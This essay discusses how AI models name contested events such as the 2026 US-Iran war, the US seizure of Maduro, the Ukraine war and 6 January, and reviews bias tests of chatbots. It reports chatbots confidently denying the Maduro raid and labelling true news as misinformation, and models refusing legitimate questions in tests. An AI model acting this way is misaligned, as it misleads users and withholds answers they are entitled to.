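Wikipedia's editors must choose a single title for each article. Under the site's article titles policy, they base titles on how reliable English-language sources refer to the subject. If one name clearly dominates, they generally use it even when it is loaded. The Boston Massacre, in which British soldiers killed five colonists in 1770, keeps its usual name for this reason. If no name dominates, editors write a neutral description instead.

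The rules for the text of an article are stricter. Editors should not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions. They should avoid labels such as "terrorist" unless reliable sources widely use them, in which case they should attribute the label to those sources.

The policy on titles makes an editor's own sympathies less important, and no government can change a title by decree. Its weakness is that editors inherit whatever habits their sources share. If most American newspapers write "captured" because the first official announcement used that word, it will look like the common name. Reprints of one agency's story can make the word look even more common.

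In July 2024, after a long argument, Wikipedia editors changed the title of an article about allegations of genocide in Gaza to "Gaza genocide". Supporters pointed to the many scholars who used the term. Opponents replied that the International Court of Justice hadn't ruled and that the new title presented an accusation as fact. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, criticised the article for asserting genocide in Wikipedia's own voice.

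Few people will read the title "Gaza genocide" as only identifying a topic, because the accusation is grave and many people sincerely make it. Defenders of the title can say that an article called "Loch Ness Monster" doesn't commit anyone to believing in the monster, but an AI answer doesn't need a title. It has room for a whole sentence, so it can report who has found genocide and who denies it.

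A common name helps readers recognise an event, but its popularity is weak evidence that it is accurate. Common names work best for events that historians have had decades to argue about. They also vary by language, because each edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, announced a working group to explore common standards for neutrality policies. *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025) describes the effect on the editions' independence as unclear.

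### "Is the US at war with Iran?"

An evasive answer would be "The situation is complex, and whether it amounts to a war depends on whom you ask." A partisan one would be "No. America carried out limited, defensive strikes against the world's worst sponsor of terrorism." In early December 2026, a good answer would be:

> Yes. The US and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. A ceasefire agreed in June broke down. The fighting is much lighter now, but the US is still blockading Iran's ports. American politicians who avoid the word "war" are mostly arguing about whether President Trump needed approval from Congress, which hasn't declared war.

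The answer begins with "yes" because the fighting meets the ordinary meaning of "war" and most scholarly definitions. Robert Johnson, who directs a centre on war at Oxford, told FactCheck.org that war is "a contest of organised polities using lethal armed force at scale", and that the US was in one. The directors of the Correlates of War Project, a database of wars since 1816, agreed that the fighting was "sustained combat". But the project lists a conflict as a war only after 1,000 members of the combatants' armed forces have died in battle, and the figures available in March weren't enough to establish whether that had happened.

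Answering only "yes" when asked whether there is a war might sound like support for the Democrats. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, used Trump's references to "war" to argue that the president had acted unconstitutionally. Mentioning Congress separates whether there is a war from whether Trump was allowed to start it. Trump's wording doesn't help much with either question, since he replied "It's both" when a reporter asked on 11 March whether this was a war or "a little excursion".

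The phrase "began bombing" matters more than the noun used for the conflict. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said "We didn't start this war", while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it "a war imposed on us". Both call it a war but disagree about who is to blame. An answer that gives the date and says who began bombing identifies who started this round of fighting, without judging whether earlier hostilities justified it.

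The hardest choice is whether to write about the war in the present tense. The Arms Control Association says the June memorandum "ended" the war, but the same article describes a later letter from Vice President JD Vance proposing talks on ending it. Trump had already declared the ceasefire over in July (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). The memorandum expired on 17 August with no permanent deal (Scripps News, 2026, *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight*).

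On 4 December CBS News' *Live Updates* reported new attacks on tankers and at least 163 vessels redirected by the American blockade. The same day, Charles (2026) called the conflict a "nine-month war" in *Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran*, published on the conservative site Townhall. So the present tense is accurate, and its use isn't limited to one political camp.

"Blockading" is also a deliberate choice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that the blockade was a defensive measure and "not an act of war", according to Just Security. The US military uses the word "blockade", so the answer can too, without adopting Rubio's view of its legal meaning.

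### "Was Maduro kidnapped?"

"The circumstances of Maduro's departure from Venezuela remain controversial" would be evasive, and "departure" makes it sound as though he caught a flight. "Yes. Trump's thugs kidnapped Venezuela's president to steal its oil" would be partisan. A better answer would be:

> US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, in a raid that killed dozens of people, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Venezuela's government hadn't consented. Whether this was kidnapping depends on whether the US had a legal right to take him. Most international lawyers who have written about the raid think it was illegal, while the US government calls it a lawful arrest.

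The answer begins with who took Maduro, because the question leaves that out. It doesn't open with "yes" or "no" because either would treat the legal dispute as settled. Giving only the two governments' positions would be evasive, so the answer also includes which way most lawyers lean and the main fact they rely on, Venezuela's lack of consent. A reader who thinks any unlawful seizure is a kidnapping can use this to decide whether Maduro was kidnapped.

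An illegal raid and a kidnapping are separate legal claims, so the answer doesn't say "yes" even if most lawyers think the raid was illegal. Critics of the raid may find this too cautious, and they have a point. Supporters may find "seized" too critical, but an arrest by force is also a seizure.

The answer mentions the dead because an argument about one man's capture easily leaves them out. It gives Maduro no title because "former" and "current" can each seem to take a side in the dispute over his immunity. JURIST's *Maduro and Flores plead not guilty in Manhattan federal court* (2026) calls him "the former president", but in September his lawyer claimed that he was immune from prosecution as a head of state, according to ABC News' *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims* (2026). His trial is due in 2027, as reported in Law360's *Maduro Gets 2027 Trial Date, Plans To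 Challenge Indictment*. If readers might not recognise his name, "who was governing Venezuela" identifies him without taking a side.

### "Is Russia's special military operation a war?"

Here an evasive answer might be "Russia calls it a special military operation, while Ukraine and its allies call it a war." Both statements are true, but they leave the reader exactly where the question began. A partisan answer would be "No. Russia is conducting a limited operation to protect the people of Donbas." A good answer can be very short:

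> Yes. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and began the largest war in Europe since 1945. "Special military operation" is the Russian government's name for it.

The answer doesn't explain the basis of the dispute because informed people don't seriously dispute that this is a war. Even Russian officials have called it one. Vladimir Putin spoke of ending "this war" in December 2022, and in March 2024 his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the operation had become a war once the West took Ukraine's side. A longer answer could mention these remarks, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because an army crossed a border, another army resisted, and they fought for years.

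"Invaded" is the ordinary verb for an army that crosses a border by force against the wishes of the government on the other side, and it would apply equally to an American army that did the same. A cautious model might write "entered" because "invaded" sounds critical, but "entered" leaves out the use of force. The official Russian name is in quotation marks, with an attribution, because the answer is reporting the phrase.

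Someone who asks only whether the conflict in Ukraine is a war doesn't need a history of Russian censorship. If they also want to know why Russia avoids the word, the answer should include one more sentence, perhaps saying that Russia's media regulator ordered news outlets in 2022 not to use it.

### "Was 6 January an insurrection?"

"Americans remain deeply divided over how to characterise the events of that day" is evasive, although polls support it. "Yes, and anyone who denies it is an enemy of democracy" is partisan, as is "No, it was a peaceful protest that the media exaggerated." A good answer would be:

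> State courts in Colorado and New Mexico found that the events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were an insurrection. A crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the building, injured about 140 police officers and stopped Congress for several hours from certifying Joe Biden's election. The US Supreme Court later reversed the Colorado decision without deciding whether there had been an insurrection. Prosecutors charged nobody with insurrection, though juries found leaders of two groups guilty of seditious conspiracy. People still disagree about whether using force to stop the transfer of power is enough, or whether an insurrection also needs a plan to take over.

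This is the longest of the four answers because each ruling misleads on its own. Someone who reads only about the state courts may think the matter is closed, and someone who reads only about the charges prosecutors didn't bring may think they found nothing serious. If space is short, a writer can cut the details about the charges before cutting the Supreme Court's reversal.

The courts come first because they answer the question, whereas a poll would only show how other people answer it. "Broke into" is plainer than "stormed", which suggests a military assault, and much more accurate than "entered". The answer describes a crowd and doesn't call each person in it an insurrectionist.

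Swapping the parties is particularly useful here. A model should write the same paragraph, with the same verbs, about a crowd of Democrats who broke into the Capitol to stop a Republican's certification and injured as many officers. It should also give the two courts the same weight as it would if they had ruled against a Democrat.

### Loaded questions and difficult requests

When someone asks "Why did the US kidnap Maduro?", they want to know the reason, so the model can replace "kidnapped" with "seized" without commenting on the change. It can answer that US officials said they seized Maduro to put him on trial for drug offences. It can add that, as Salina Post reported, Trump also said the US would "run" Venezuela temporarily, which suggests a wider aim.

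Using a different word from the user's without comment is a silent correction, and some users will see it that way, but it lets the model avoid both repeating the user's word and arguing about it. If the user asks about the change, the model should explain it in a sentence or two. If the user's word is accurate, as "massacre" often is, the model should keep it.

When a question rests on a false assumption, the answer should correct it openly. For example, if someone asks why the Supreme Court ruled that 6 January wasn't an insurrection, the answer should begin by saying that the court didn't decide that question.

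Users sometimes demand a single word. "Yes" is an honest one-word answer about Iran, Ukraine and whether Egypt's army carried out a coup in 2013. Replying "complicated" to any of these would be using the word limit as an excuse not to answer. For "Was Maduro kidnapped?", the best single word is probably "disputed", with a short reason if the user will tolerate one. A strict user may call that a dodge, but "yes" and "no" would both express more certainty than the evidence allows.

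When a user asks for writing that argues one side, the model can use that side's words. A speech for a rally against the raid can use "kidnapped" throughout, and a speech defending the raid can say that American forces brought a wanted man to justice. Neither needs a paragraph for the opposition, because people expect a speech to take a side. The facts still have to be right, so the first speech shouldn't invent casualties and the second shouldn't claim that Venezuela consented. If the same user then asks a plain question about the raid, the model should go back to "seized", because asking for a speech doesn't show that the user wants later answers to use its language.

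When translating, a model should convey the source's wording, even if it is misleading. Kommersant's phrase should become "military operation" in English, even if the translator thinks "war" is more accurate. A translator can add a note, but correcting the text would hide how Kommersant describes the campaign.

Omissions can do more damage than a badly chosen word. According to Lawfare, Maduro said in Spanish at his first court appearance in New York that he considered himself a prisoner of war, and the interpreter didn't relay it. Anyone relying on the English would have heard him complain of kidnapping but missed his claim about which law protects him.

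Translated quotations are also poor evidence of which verb a speaker chose. JURIST quotes Maduro as saying both that he was "captured" and that he was "a kidnapped president". He was speaking Spanish, so "captured" is a translator's choice and doesn't show that he accepts the American verb. The Turkish site Harici and Morning Star both put the opening sentence of the leaked BBC memo in quotation marks, but with the clauses in a different order, which suggests that one version was translated into another language and back. The change was harmless, but a model shouldn't present such a text as someone's exact words.

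When a model writes its own answer in another language, it should aim for the same meaning, not the nearest dictionary equivalent. The Spanish *secuestro* can mean a kidnapping, a hijacking or a court's seizure of property, so using it to translate "seizure" could introduce an accusation of kidnapping that was not in the English. The model also should not switch to "special military operation" when someone asks about Ukraine in Russian.

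Very short answers, such as alerts, chart labels and voice assistant replies, have no room to explain a legal dispute, so the writer should state the actor and the action and drop the disputed noun. "US forces seize Maduro in Caracas" gives the essentials in six words. "Maduro kidnapping" and "Maduro arrest" are shorter, but each implies a judgment about whether the seizure was legal. If the disputed word is itself the news, the writer should name its source, as in "UN inquiry finds genocide in Gaza; Israel denies it".

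### Signs of an evasive answer

Writers should say who carried out an attack if they know. The omission is easiest to spot in passive sentences such as "Protesters were shot", which leaves out who fired, and that may be the most important fact. Active sentences can have the same fault, as in "Forty villagers died in an air strike", which leaves out whose aircraft it was. If nobody knows, "it isn't clear who carried out the strike" is honest. The fault is worse when it affects one side only, so that one army "kills" people and those killed by the other merely "die". Swapping the parties in the sentence usually exposes this.

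Scare quotes let a writer cast doubt on a word without giving a reason. If challenged about "the 'massacre' at the village", the writer can say that the marks only show that the term is someone else's. Quotation marks are fine when the sentence identifies the speaker or discusses the word itself. Otherwise, the writer should either use the word without quotation marks or choose another.

Abstract nouns such as "tensions", "clashes" and "events" deserve suspicion. "Clashes" is accurate when two groups fight each other but is a poor word for police firing into a fleeing crowd. An answer that calls the subject complex without explaining how also deserves suspicion.

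An answer that lists views without facts is evasive, though it can look respectable because each claim is true and has a source. For example, an answer about Egypt in 2013 might report that some people call Morsi's removal a coup, that others call it a revolution, and that the US declined to call it either. A quick test is to delete every sentence that only reports what somebody thinks. Nothing would be left of this answer, but a good one would still contain the facts that the army detained an elected president and suspended the constitution after mass protests.

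## Naming events that are recent or still changing

The method for writing an answer starts with the facts, which a model may not have. On the morning of 3 January 2026, hours after US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT gave a journalist an answer denying that the seizure had happened. When an answer makes this mistake, the choice between "captured" and "kidnapped" doesn't arise.

### Training cutoffs and web search

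A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. The ChatGPT version that the journalist used had a cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), so its training data did not cover the raid, which happened more than a year later.

Two things probably explain why ChatGPT contradicted the user instead of just saying that it had no information. Its training data contained a great many pages describing Maduro as Venezuela's president and none describing him as a prisoner in New York. Developers also train models to correct users' false assumptions, which helps when someone asks about a ruling that no court ever made, but a model without access to recent news can't easily distinguish a false assumption from a real event after its training cutoff.

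Web search can fill the gap. The system sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input, so the model can use that text as well as its training. But searching costs money and slows the reply, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. Software decides when to search, and CJR notes that companies don't disclose how it decides.

If the software doesn't search, the model can still avoid denying the event by answering, "I can't confirm this. My training data ends in September 2024, so it may have happened since." This answer is accurate whether the event is real or invented. OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer.

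### Tests after the Venezuela raid

The journalist worked for the technology magazine Wired, which asked four AI systems why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's account of the test, which took place shortly before 9 am Eastern time. Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

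*Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity got the news of a raid wrong hours after it happened, while Claude and Gemini did not. Claude and Gemini almost certainly searched the web, since the raid was too recent to be in any training data. ChatGPT could have searched but evidently didn't. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing on it.

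Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the correct answer probably came from the search. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok on the raid at about the same time and found that most answered accurately.

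These tests were small, and newer versions have since replaced the chatbots tested. They show that a chatbot with search access can still deny a major event, but not how often this happens.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. The Tow Center's researchers called them a "product defect", which is fairer because the companies advertise search as the fix for outdated training data. The tone of the answers made the errors worse. Perplexity suggested that claims of Maduro's capture "likely originate from misinformation", so a person who had read accurate news that morning might have concluded that it was fake.

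Some suspicion was reasonable. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reports that the raid was real but widely shared pictures of Maduro under guard were fake. A good answer that morning would have confirmed the raid and warned about the pictures.

Wired's question also used the word "invaded", which is debatable for a raid that ended within hours, and a model could reasonably have replaced it with "raided". ChatGPT's statement that the US "has not invaded Venezuela" might have been defensible as a point about that word, but ChatGPT also denied that anyone had captured Maduro. A model should confirm what happened before it questions the user's wording.

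### How often assistants get the news wrong

A much larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives some idea of how common errors were in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four assistants in 14 languages (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

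*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* describes at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Those two figures add up to 51%, six points more than the 45% total, so at least 6% of the answers had both faults. The 20% includes invented details as well as outdated information, so it doesn't show how many answers were simply out of date. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

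The evaluators knew the news well, but they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. The EBU and BBC reported improvements since an earlier BBC study. Models have changed a great deal since 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to how today's assistants perform. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

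The study didn't measure the choice of contested terms, but a companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists several faults that affect that choice, including an overconfident tone, refusal to answer legitimate news questions and too much sensitivity to how the user words a question.

### The changing status of the Iran war

A single search would have corrected ChatGPT about the raid. The war with Iran is harder, because news pages that were accurate when published now contradict each other. A model could find one page from May 2026 in which the president says hostilities are over and another from July in which the US is bombing Iran every night.

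| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What a careful answer would have called it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The US and Israel began bombing Iran, which fired back | Strikes and retaliation; a war within days |
| 7 April | The US and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire, later extended | A war under a ceasefire |
| 1 May | Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" | A ceasefire, with a US blockade still in force |
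| 7 May | The US struck two places on Iran's coast | New US strikes despite a ceasefire |
| 14 June | The two governments announced a memorandum to end the war | An agreement to end the war |
| July | Trump declared the ceasefire over, and the US bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row | A war that had resumed |
| Late July | Both sides stopped their attacks | A pause in the war |
| 17 August | The memorandum expired | A pause, with no agreement in force |
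| September to early December | The two sides exchanged limited strikes, and the US continued a renewed blockade | A war, with much lighter fighting than in March |

The letter to Congress is the hardest entry. Trump sent it on Friday 1 May, although some accounts date it 2 May. Jalonick, Groves and Kim (2026), in *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, report that 1 May was the legal deadline for getting Congress's approval. Trump argued that the deadline didn't apply because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April. But the US Navy was still blockading Iran, and Trump warned in the same letter that the Iranian threat remained "significant".

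The administration's account was also unsettled. The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told a congressional hearing that under a ceasefire the 60-day clock "pauses or stops". Unlike Trump's argument, his didn't require the war to be over, because a paused clock can start again. A legal expert at a Brookings event found it implausible that a partial ceasefire had ended the hostilities. An answer written that day could have reported the ceasefire and the blockade as facts and attributed "terminated" to Trump.

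The US struck Iran's Qeshm port and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said this neither restarted the war nor broke the ceasefire, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). After one exchange of fire, it can be a matter of judgement whether a ceasefire has collapsed, because both parties may want to keep it. "The US struck Iran despite the ceasefire" avoids guessing whether it has collapsed, and would have been just as accurate if the strikes had continued.

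In June, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". The ceasefire broke down two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). On 28 June the US and Iran agreed to "stand down for now", as an official put it in DW (2026), but the fighting resumed in July. An answer written on the day of Sharif's announcement would still be accurate if it had said "The US and Iran have agreed to end the war", because that describes what they did, whereas "The war is over" would have been wrong within two weeks.

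The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) recounts that after 13 nights of bombing, Iran promised to hold its fire for as long as the US did. Its September update classified the fighting as an "Interstate War" that was getting worse, though its title used the milder word "conflict". An AI answer based only on the title could wrongly suggest that the Council did not consider the fighting a war.

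### Rules for revising a name

Between April and late July the governments announced a halt or an end to the fighting five times, and American strikes on Iran followed each time. A model that accepted every announcement would have described the war as halted or over five times. It is safer to report announcements immediately but change the description of the war only when events confirm them.

It also helps to separate the name of an event from its current state. CBS News headlines did this well by keeping the noun "war" and changing the verb as events changed. In June, the headline of *Trump says U.S. to hit Iran "very hard"* included the words "war reignites". The July headlines included *Iran says 14 killed in U.S. strikes as war ramps back up* and later *U.S.-Iran war appears to pause as Trump gives space for talks*.

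Three rules cover most of the remaining difficulties.

A claim about an event that is recent or still changing should include a date. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) describes the two countries as trading limited strikes "as of September 2026". A reader who finds that sentence in December knows to check for later news. A date matters even more in an AI answer, because people copy answers into documents and messages without noting when they got them.

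An answer could say what would change its choice of word. For example, it could read, "As of 5 December 2026, the US and Iran are at war. If the strikes stopped for several months and the US lifted its blockade, it would be reasonable to say that the war had ended." The number of months is a judgement, but one quiet month was too short a test in this war, since the calm after 7 April lasted about four weeks and the one that began in late July lasted until September. Not every answer needs the second sentence of the example, but the model's policy should contain it.

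**Later events should not change how an answer describes earlier ones.** If the US and Iran make peace in 2027, an answer about March 2026 should still call the fighting a war, as AP has promised to do in its own reporting. Answers should also still say that there was a ceasefire in April, even though it failed.

A model should also distinguish between a statement that has become outdated and one that was wrong from the start. "The ceasefire is holding" may be accurate on Monday and need revising on Wednesday. ChatGPT's denial of the raid was already wrong when it appeared, and if a user points this out, the honest response is to admit the error rather than suggest that the situation has changed.

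The right wording can also change years after the event, as it did when the International Court of Justice ruled on the Rohingya genocide in November 2026. Unless it searches, a model whose training data ends before the ruling will keep attributing the word "genocide" to others, and nobody is likely to notice because the older wording still sounds responsible.

### Words that arrive with search results

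In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the raid on Venezuela. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarised the report and described an operation to "capture" the "former" president. Christou's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* (2026) described an operation to "kidnap" Maduro. The Guardian published Christou's article with "raid" in the headline, and the title with "abduction" appears on a human rights website that listed the article.

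A user who asks about Claude's role in the raid isn't asking what to call it, but a model that summarises the top-ranked page will still adopt that page's word, "capture" or "kidnap", as its own. It may use the other word the next day if the ranking changes.

Reporting verbs cause a less obvious version of this problem. In AP's headline about the May letter, Trump was "claiming" that hostilities had terminated, a verb that invites doubt. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) used "declares", which can suggest that the president settled the matter by saying so. In the headline of Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026), Trump told Congress that the "war is over", but the sentence the article quotes from the letter refers to "hostilities". "Trump wrote that hostilities had terminated" is plainer than any of these.

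The best protection is for the model to take facts from search results but choose its words according to its own policy. Comparing outlets from several countries helps show which words are house style.

### Who should decide

A model with search should report changes in the facts at once, such as new strikes after a ceasefire collapses overnight. Changing the default name for an event requires more deliberation, because it affects every later answer and people will reasonably ask for the reason.

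A small, named group at the developer should make that decision and publish the word, the date, the reasons and what would lead it to reconsider. The group can consult news agencies and lawyers but need not follow their advice. A government involved in the fighting should have no vote, as the official's account of the May strikes illustrates. Until the group has met, the model can use plain verbs such as "bombed" and "seized", which rarely need revising.

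A private company already has influence over how people describe wars, since its model will use some word by default. This is a reply to the objection that choosing the word deliberately gives the company too much influence.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. Anthropic said it couldn't comment on whether the military had used Claude in the raid on Venezuela. If the report is right, a developer's staff could be choosing the name for an operation in which its own product was used. Other AI companies that sell to armed forces could face the same conflict. The developer should disclose the connection and have someone outside the company review the wording.

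## Testing a model's wording

A developer that has chosen a word for an event still has to check that its model uses it, and reading a few answers isn't enough. Most published tests measure general political bias or compare answers across languages, and few measure which names a model uses for events. Anyone building a test of event names can still learn from the designs and mistakes of these tests.

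### OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (large language models; 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. OpenAI chose 100 topics, mostly from US party platforms and cultural arguments, and wrote five questions on each. One was neutral, two leaned mildly liberal or conservative, and two were emotionally charged. A charged conservative question about the border begins "Our country is being invaded", so the model had to answer a user who took a contested term for granted.

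GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes
- echoing and amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All four did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal ones had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI has released much newer models since, so these figures are out of date.

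A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. That is reassuring about ChatGPT as a whole, but it is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most people ask about other things. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI didn't publish the share of political questions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rate.

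The evaluation has larger gaps for someone interested in event names. OpenAI began with US English and reported only that early results showed the same main kinds of bias elsewhere. The evaluation left out web search and had no separate score for accuracy, so an answer with an invented death toll could still be scored as unbiased. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that they would publish further results within months (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*).

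### Scoring balance

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test built on pairs of requests. One request in each pair favours the left and the other the right, and a grader decides whether the model helped with both equally. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All five are now old models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

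Anthropic was open about the uncertainty in such scores. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the company acknowledged there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts that a Claude model had already graded, and the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives, whereas Claude failed such pairs. A model whose answers were useful to neither side could therefore score well or badly depending on the grader. This is a serious weakness when testing event names, because saying "it's complex" is the most common way to avoid using a word.

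### Changing the language of the question

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli and 50 Turkish airstrikes. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. Estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

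These averages exclude answers in which GPT-3.5 denied the strike or described a different event. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 Hebrew and 52 Turkish answers that professed no knowledge of the event, compared with seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. Treating the evasive answers as estimates of zero would raise the gap to more than 50%. Excluding evasive answers from a test can therefore hide much of the difference between languages.

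The vocabulary also differed by language. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, "terrorist" appeared more than six times as often in the Hebrew answers as in the Arabic ones, while mentions of killed children were six times as common in the Arabic answers.

GPT-3.5's death tolls in Arabic were well above those in Arabic news reports, which matched an independent database of conflict deaths, so the gap between its Arabic and Hebrew answers doesn't show that the Hebrew ones hid the truth. The model seems to have confused small strikes with famous ones, or their death tolls with running totals. Finding out which answers are wrong requires checking them against the facts, because comparing two languages only shows that the answers differ. A small check on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, found the same pattern, but both models are now out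 of date.

Territorial disputes raise the same problem. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, wrote multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. Where one country clearly controlled the territory, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% when asked in a rival claimant's language. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper narrowed the gap, with rates of 74.6% and 67.7%, but made its answers less consistent on territories without a single recognised controller.

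GPT-4 chose Russia when asked in Russian whose territory Crimea is, and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. The inconsistency arose partly because the question made the model pick one country. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, while most states regard it as Ukrainian. If allowed to answer in a full sentence, a model could say both in either language, so a test of naming should use open questions.

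*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, September 2026) tested much newer models. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war, ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

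| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much less in some than in others. Countries whose languages produced relatively pro-Russian scores tended to have publics more favourable to Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text may be one cause, but didn't trace any.

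A score of zero would not be ideal here. One statement is that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and agreeing with it as much as with its Ukrainian counterpart would be false balance. The real fault is the gap between languages, because the evidence about the war doesn't depend on who is asking. Some of that gap may come from poor comprehension, which would pull scores in a little-used language like Sango towards the middle, but this can't easily explain the scores in Russian and Chinese, which the models handle well.

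*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) shows why testers also need many versions of each question. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, producing a case for, a case against and a neutral account. They then measured where the neutral account fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12%, but systematic variation was just 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among prompts on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model, mostly due to differences in phrasing. A tester who asks one question once in each language can easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of language.

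### Changing the country or a single word

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat the same act differently when another country commits it. With help from international lawyers, they wrote 61 scenarios involving war crimes, genocide, aggression and other violations, then swapped the attacker and victim and kept everything else the same. Seven models answered 5,600 pairs of prompts. A grader scored each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of difference, including loaded language and the assignment of responsibility, for a maximum of 15.

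The models' average scores on countries in conflict or political tension ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. Every model was less consistent on these countries than on fictional or uncontested ones, and for six of the seven, the gap grew most in loaded language. Averaged across models, China and Taiwan scored 5.33 and Russia and Ukraine 5.24, compared with 3.13 for Greece and Turkey.

A test of event names should copy two controls from Abboud and colleagues. They used fictional countries to measure how much a model varies when it has no history to draw on. They also reworded the opening sentence without changing the countries, to measure how much the model varies for no political reason, and found that it varied a lot. Without these controls, a tester would mistake nearly all of a model's ordinary inconsistency for prejudice.

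GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest score, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Those refusals failed some users but didn't raise its score. Qwen3.5-122B, from China's Alibaba, rejected the scenario's premise for only one country in 22.3% of the pairs involving tension or conflict, for example by calling the events factually wrong. This also failed some users, and it raised Qwen's score. The study tested open-weight models in English, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have done.

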